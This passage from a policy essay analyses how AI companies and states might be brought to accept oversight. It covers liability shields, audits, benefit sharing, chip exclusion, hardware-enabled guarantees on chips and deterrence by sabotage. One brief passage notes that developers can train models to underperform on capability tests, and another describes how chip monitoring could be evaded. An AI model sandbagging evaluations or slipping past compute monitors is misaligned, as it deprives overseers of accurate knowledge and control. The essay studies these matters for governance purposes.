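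Liability is the least certain factor. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. Outside reports could help the company show that it had taken care, or they could give its opponents a list of dangers it knew about. INPO's members avoid that risk by keeping its reports out of lawsuits where they can. AI evaluators exist partly to inform the public, so doing the same with their reports would defeat much of their purpose. Fear of lawsuits may therefore explain some requests for redaction, but the companies have given only trade secrets and security as reasons.

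### Why companies will not pause alone

Pausing the development of a new model could lose a company its place in the industry, a greater loss than the secrets and embarrassment that come with outside evaluation. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the policy came to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

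The acceptance rule explains why the lead matters. Suppose each company gains 10 if they all pause, but a company that pauses alone loses 30 as customers and staff move to its rivals. It will pause only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the others will too. A company far enough ahead to lose only 5 needs to be only 33 per cent sure. Anthropic may have made its original pledge sincerely and still found it too risky to keep once competitors caught up. The change also made the commitment problem worse for everyone else, because if the company best known for promising to pause will not do so alone, its rivals have less reason to expect restraint from anybody.

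Amodei's essay proposed that companies coordinate to deal with this problem. Embedded evaluators could help, because a company might slow down if someone it trusted confirmed that its competitors had slowed down too. The evaluators would need to know about every large training run at every leading company and be free to tell the others. But OpenAI's November agreements cover only selected models and questions, and their confidentiality terms exist to keep information from competitors. METR could use its access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to learn how the models in that run behave, but not whether OpenAI had kept to an agreed pace.

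Even with perfect information, the companies would face the same problem as Fearon's gunslingers, because the Accord gives nobody the power to punish a company that races ahead. Some employees want the government to take that role. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes Wang, who wrote before her dismissal that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of the staff of the leading AI companies.

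Companies sometimes slow down without a guarantee. In December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run, the first and largest stage of building a new model, until at least January 2027. A company gives up much less by delaying for weeks than by pausing indefinitely, so the delay is consistent with the February change. It resembles the gradual concessions that Fearon thought possible between states, though it may also have had technical or commercial causes.

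### Liability shields and required audits

State legislators have considered both incentives and requirements. Drafts of California's SB 813 offered AI companies protection from liability in return for certification by an outside body. Illinois's SB 315 relies on mandatory audits instead.

By the test set out earlier, a shield like the one in the California drafts is mostly a material benefit and does little to address the risk of leaked secrets. It is also a conditional incentive if the company has to keep renewing its certificate. The shield could make certification attractive to a company that expects to be sued often, as OpenAI now might.

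A liability shield may remove a reason to be careful. Suppose a company can fix a fault for 20, and an unfixed fault has a 30 per cent chance of causing damages of 100. The company expects to lose 30 by leaving the fault, so it pays for the repair. If certification limits the damages to 20, the expected loss falls to 6. The company now does better to wait and see whether the certifier finds the fault, because the repair will cost no more later. A shield therefore requires either a very good certifier or a penalty for concealing known faults. If companies can choose among certifiers, they also have reason to pick a lenient one.

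A company that must undergo an audit remains liable, so it still has its own reason to look for faults. The requirement also applies to competitors under the same law, so the company need not fear being the only one to open up. But requiring an audit does not determine what the auditor may see. In the chemical industry, companies chose and paid the outside auditors used for certification. Under a loosely written law, an AI company could do the same, and could still decide which employees the auditor meets. Kokotajlo wants the law to require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators, so it does neither.

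## Proposals for states to accept oversight of AI

A government that slows down its own AI companies gives foreign ones a chance to overtake them. States therefore face much the same problem as the companies, and there is no higher authority to enforce an agreement between them. Researchers have proposed offering states access to AI or protection from a rival's growing power if they accept shared oversight, and cutting off their chips or trade if they refuse. Another proposal relies on rivals threatening to sabotage any AI project that goes too far.

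The offer needed to persuade a state depends on how advanced its AI industry is. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) uses the term "frontier AI states" for countries whose companies develop the most advanced general-purpose models. In January 2025 these were mainly the United States and China. A country without such companies has few AI secrets for inspectors to expose, so L in the acceptance rule is small and a payment may be enough. The United States and China would be giving inspectors access to an industry on which their future military power may depend.

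### A race between a leader and a follower

An invented example shows why payment is less likely to persuade two states that are racing to build a very powerful AI system. Racing carries a 0.2 chance of a disaster in which each state loses 100 and neither wins anything. Otherwise, the leader has a 0.7 chance of winning a prize worth 100, and the follower has a 0.3 chance. The expected value of racing is 36 for the leader (0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 100) and 4 for the follower (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100). If they cooperate, avoid the disaster and divide the 100, both do better than by racing as long as the follower's share is between 4 and 64.

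The two governments have room to bargain only because a deal avoids the disaster. If both put the chance of disaster at 0.02, the race is worth 66.6 to one and 27.4 to the other, which leaves only 6 to bargain over. Governments that doubt the danger therefore have little reason to accept burdensome oversight.

Even when both the leader and the follower take the danger seriously, the follower has to believe the leader's promise. Suppose the leader offers it 30. Once the leader has the system, it may keep everything and use its new strength to impose a further loss of 50 on the follower. If the chance of this is q, the follower expects 30(1 − q) − 50q, which is better than racing only if q is below about 0.33.

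| Offer to the follower | Highest chance of betrayal it can accept |
|---|---|
| A promise of 30 | about 33% |
| A promise of 64, the most the leader would give | 53% |
| 30 that the leader cannot take back | 52% |
| A promise of 30, with protection from the loss of 50 | 87% |

Protecting the follower helps far more than doubling its payment. A promise of benefits from a state that is growing stronger therefore needs its own guarantee, and it is unclear who could provide one. Britain could send troops to Rhodesia, but no third party is strong enough to protect China from the United States, or the United States from China.

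### Paying states with access to AI

Benefit sharing means giving other states access to AI systems, computing power or the income from them. Dennis and colleagues found that some people call for it to speed up growth in poorer countries, while others want those countries to be able to develop their own AI. Frontier AI states may also use it to win partners, for instance by making access conditional on compliance with safety rules.

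In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed an agreement based on such an exchange. The name refers to Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA. Members would regulate their most advanced AI developers, share the benefits of AI with one another, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The benefits would compensate states for the burden of the rules. O'Keefe suggested cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, and cash. He wanted the recipients to take the lead in deciding which benefits they would find attractive, partly because some people in poorer countries feel that programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short of their promises.

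The benefit has to be something a state cannot easily get elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and that markets may spread AI quickly without any agreement. O'Keefe recognised that China may also offer technology with fewer conditions. Canada had the same worry about rival suppliers when it sold reactors to South Korea.

Scarcer benefits are more attractive but also more dangerous to share. A state that receives advanced chips and a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could leave the agreement and keep both. O'Keefe concluded that benefits must give recipients real power without letting them keep it if they leave, and thought the agreement might depend on finding tools that do both. But safeguards against a recipient cheating usually leave it vulnerable if the donor breaks its promises.

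| What the state receives | If the state breaks the terms | If the donor breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the donor's computers | the donor can end access | the state loses access |
| Cash in instalments | the donor can stop paying | the state keeps what it already has |
| Chips and model weights | the state keeps both | the state keeps both |
| A sealed copy of a model on chips in its own country | the state can use the model but not copy or alter it | the state can go on using the model |

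The sealed copy comes from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for secure chips. It would give the recipient private access that the donor could not withdraw, just as the leader in the example cannot take back the 30. But the donor would lose its means of punishing a breach. It could regain some of that power by sharing one model irrevocably and making access to the next conditional on compliance, since a model soon falls behind newer ones.

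Depending on a donor is dangerous even for a state with no secrets. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. A government that ran its hospitals and tax office on a foreign model would struggle to refuse the donor's demands on unrelated matters. A weaker state might reasonably prefer cash or its own computers over access to a better foreign model.

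### Exclusion from chips and trade

*Chips for Peace* relies on the threat of exclusion as much as on rewards. When O'Keefe wrote it, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and lose access to the best AI hardware and software, which puts coercive pressure on states that already buy these chips.

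An international organisation would write the safety standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services. But only the few governments that control the supply of chips could impose the main penalty, which is withholding chips, so the agreement would depend on their willingness to lose sales.

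The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that overly strict American export controls would cut US technology companies off from major markets and probably slow AI development. It also warned that large-scale smuggling would continue if the government mostly dropped controls on countries other than China. Carnegie favoured sorting countries into tiers and using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". Withholding chips should work best on these countries, because they want the chips and cannot make their own.

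In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy under licence, while it tries to build its own chip industry. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, exclusion still hurts China, but it also gives China a reason to develop chips that other countries cannot withhold.

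Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader form of exclusion called jurisdictional certification. An international body would certify that a state regulates AI to an agreed standard, instead of checking each company itself. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a state would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states to be certified. Ordinary trade officials could enforce this, and a country that ignored the standard would lose customers without anyone having to send troops or raise a fund.

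The trade rule also makes it expensive to join early. Suppose a state trades AI products with 40 others, its trade with each is worth 0.5, and meeting the standard costs it 6. If certified states trade no AI products with uncertified ones and 10 partners are certified, staying out costs the state 5. Joining costs it 21, which is the 6 plus the 15 in lost trade with the other 30 partners. When 30 partners have joined, staying out costs 15 and joining costs 11. The two costs are equal when 26 partners, or about two-thirds, have joined.

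The first members would therefore need another reason to join, such as fear of an AI disaster. Whether the largest economies joined would also matter more than the number of members. If the United States joined and China did not, a country that bought most of its AI products from China might do better to stay out, no matter how many small states had certificates.

### Promises about the balance of power

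Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider what a weaker state would want from a stronger one. A balance-of-power guarantee is a promise that AI will not put one major state far ahead of the others. Under a sovereignty guarantee, one state may take such a lead, but it promises that its AI will not threaten other states' independence, above all by making their nuclear deterrents useless. Although both are called guarantees, they are security assurances unless someone else can enforce them, because they come from the state that the others fear.

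States could keep the balance of power by limiting how much computing power anyone uses to train a model. But better algorithms would still get more out of the same computing power, and a state with more chips could use its AI to find them faster. Limiting the total number of chips in data centres would reduce this advantage. Alternatively, states could share access to their best models, perhaps for a fee, or move all frontier development into one joint project.

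The most forceful option is a veto, under which each bloc's AI chips would need an operating licence that the other bloc could refuse to renew. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would seldom use the veto, but that lagging states could threaten to use it unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. This resembles power-sharing in civil wars more than an outside guarantee, because the weaker side would control some of its own protection. A leading state seems unlikely to agree, since a rival could switch off much of its computing power in a crisis.

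A state leading in AI would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because it could then keep most of the gains from AI. For example, it could promise not to build certain kinds of missile defence, as the United States and the Soviet Union once did by treaty. But nobody can list in advance the inventions that might threaten a nuclear deterrent. To check for all of them, inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system, which Aarne and Petrie describe as extremely challenging.

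They also point out that the follower's bargaining position gets worse with time. A follower that relied on a sovereignty guarantee would be far behind in wealth and technology by the time dangerous inventions appear, so it has reason to insist on a balance-of-power guarantee early. In the example, if the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the race becomes worth 56 to the leader and −16 to the follower. The most the leader would give up falls from 64 to 44, and the follower would accept almost anything.

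The same shift weakens enforcement. In the simplest agreement that Aarne and Petrie describe, states verify one another's compliance, and if one cheats, the others retaliate, probably by no longer complying themselves. A leader that has promised the follower 30 keeps 70. If the agreement collapses when the leader's chance of winning is 0.7, the leader falls back to 36 and loses 34. If its chance is 0.95, it loses only 14, so the threat of retaliation deters the leader less at the point when the follower most depends on that threat.

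### Building the inspector into the chip

Checking any of these promises involves the transparency-security trade-off, and rivals seldom agree on a neutral inspector of the kind Coe and Vaynman suggested. In work commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and colleagues propose using the chip itself as the inspector.

In their design, an AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this guarantee processor, which can monitor the chip's activity and sign statements about it with a secret digital key. The guarantee processors on many chips can combine their records into one statement, for instance that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation. A rival could confirm that the statement was true without learning the exact amount or the training method. If somebody tried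 to open the enclosure, sensors would cause the key to be erased, and the guarantee processor could no longer sign statements.

The processor could also enforce rules by stopping a training run that broke them. This would help prevent forbidden work even on smuggled chips, which inspectors can't visit. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip might stop working unless its processor received a software update about every three months. Whoever issued the updates would have great power over everyone else's computers, so states would have to agree on who would issue them and which uses nobody could block.

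Rivals would also have to trust the design. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, and Aarne and Petrie expect similar suspicions about the chips. They suggest that all sides examine an open design together. Failing that, two blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if their outputs did not match. The second processor might raise the extra cost of security from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the price of a chip.

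Representatives of each bloc would watch the factories, and inspectors would take apart about one in every thousand finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the chance that at least one was in the sample would be 63 per cent. The chance would be over 99 per cent for 5,000 devices, but only 1 per cent for 10. Breaking a limit on large training runs would take many doctored devices, so sampling would probably expose it. Stealing a model that another state had placed on sealed chips might take only one, so the factory guards and the enclosure matter more for preventing theft.

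If the enclosure held, hardware could probably verify simple claims, such as the amount of computation or a chip's approximate location, without exposing secrets. Verifying what a model can do is much harder, because a developer can train it to do badly on tests. In principle the processor could check that no such training took place, but Petrie and colleagues consider this very difficult to do while keeping the training private.

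A state could also evade the scheme with chips that lack the processor, either by stockpiling older ones or by making new ones in secret. The scheme would therefore need a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, as well as help from intelligence agencies. But the register would help anyone planning to attack a country's data centres, and Iran has shown that a state that expects to be bombed may withhold such information.

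The designers are confident that some version would work, but they concede that early ones may have weaker security and simpler rules. When they wrote, in April 2025, Nvidia's security features could not yet protect work spread across several of its chips. O'Keefe is more cautious, writing that nobody knows how well such hardware would withstand a determined and well-funded attacker, or whether states could verify an AI agreement at an acceptable cost. Nuclear inspections took decades to develop, and AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so inspectors would have to sort through far more innocent activity.

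### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain one another without trust. Under their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that tries to gain a dominant lead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might hack its training runs or, in the extreme case, attack its data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each could destroy the other. No outside body would have to enforce the arrangement, since each state would rely on its own spies, hackers and weapons.

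The follower's threat of sabotage is believable only if it is far enough behind. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of ending the race for both sides, perhaps because the leader strikes back in kind, and each side gets 0 if that happens. When the follower has a 0.3 chance of winning, it expects 4 from the race and only 2 if it tries sabotage, so the leader can ignore the threat. When its chance falls to 0.05, it expects −16 from the race and −8 from sabotage, so it would rather attack, provided that any further retaliation reduced its payoff by less than 8. The attack would lower the leader's expected payoff from 56 to 28, so the leader would give up as much as 72 to avoid it, compared with 44 without the threat.

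Sabotage could therefore restore some of the bargaining power that the follower loses as it falls behind, and give the leader a reason to accept inspection. A leader that could prove it was not building anything threatening would be safer from attack, which is the purpose of a sovereignty guarantee. But the threat works only if restraint prevents sabotage. If the leader expects its rivals to attack its data centres whatever it does, it has a strong reason to hide them and speed up its work, which is the assurance dilemma that Pauly described in Libya and Iran.

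The arrangement is also dangerous because governments would have to act on guesses about other countries' research. A false alarm could start a war over a project that posed no threat. Aarne and Petrie point out that the mutual veto over chip licences would be a milder form of the same idea. A state could switch its rival's chips back on later, but it could not undo the bombing of a data centre. However, the veto would first require an agreement and special chips, whereas states can already threaten sabotage.

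### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than any of these proposals would require. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, as President Xi Jinping ended a visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

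The same visit produced an arrangement to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Tariff cuts could serve as a material benefit in a later deal on oversight. The September AI terms required so little of either side that neither needed a material benefit to accept them.

Even for the incident channel, both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He expected the channel's survival to depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A government that reports an accident also reveals something to its rival about what its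 systems can do and how poorly it controls them.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the acceptance rule, that belief raises W, the value of refusing restraint, for China. The United States also has a reason to refuse, because any limit might end its lead.

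The talks have since become a little more specific. On the eve of a November summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing testing methods reveals little, since neither side has to show the other a model. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that he also wanted the summit to advance the dialogue, but it is not publicly clear whether the round of talks due in November took place.

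American policy on chips is moving away from the exchange O'Keefe had in mind. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent believes America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models is to stay ahead, the Straits Times reports. If the United States withholds chips whatever China does, it cannot also offer them as a reward for accepting oversight. Trump has also ruled out "globalist regulation" of AI, which makes an international inspectorate unlikely.

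According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put the agreement in a written statement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither has explained how it will work.

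Both governments could accept this promise easily because it gives nobody a right to check it. Verifying it would also be unusually hard. Aarne and Petrie discuss putting their secure chips in drones so that a state could prove that a human has to approve an attack. They call the idea speculative because inspectors might learn too much about the rest of the weapon, and an army could replace the chip with an unrestricted one as soon as a war began.
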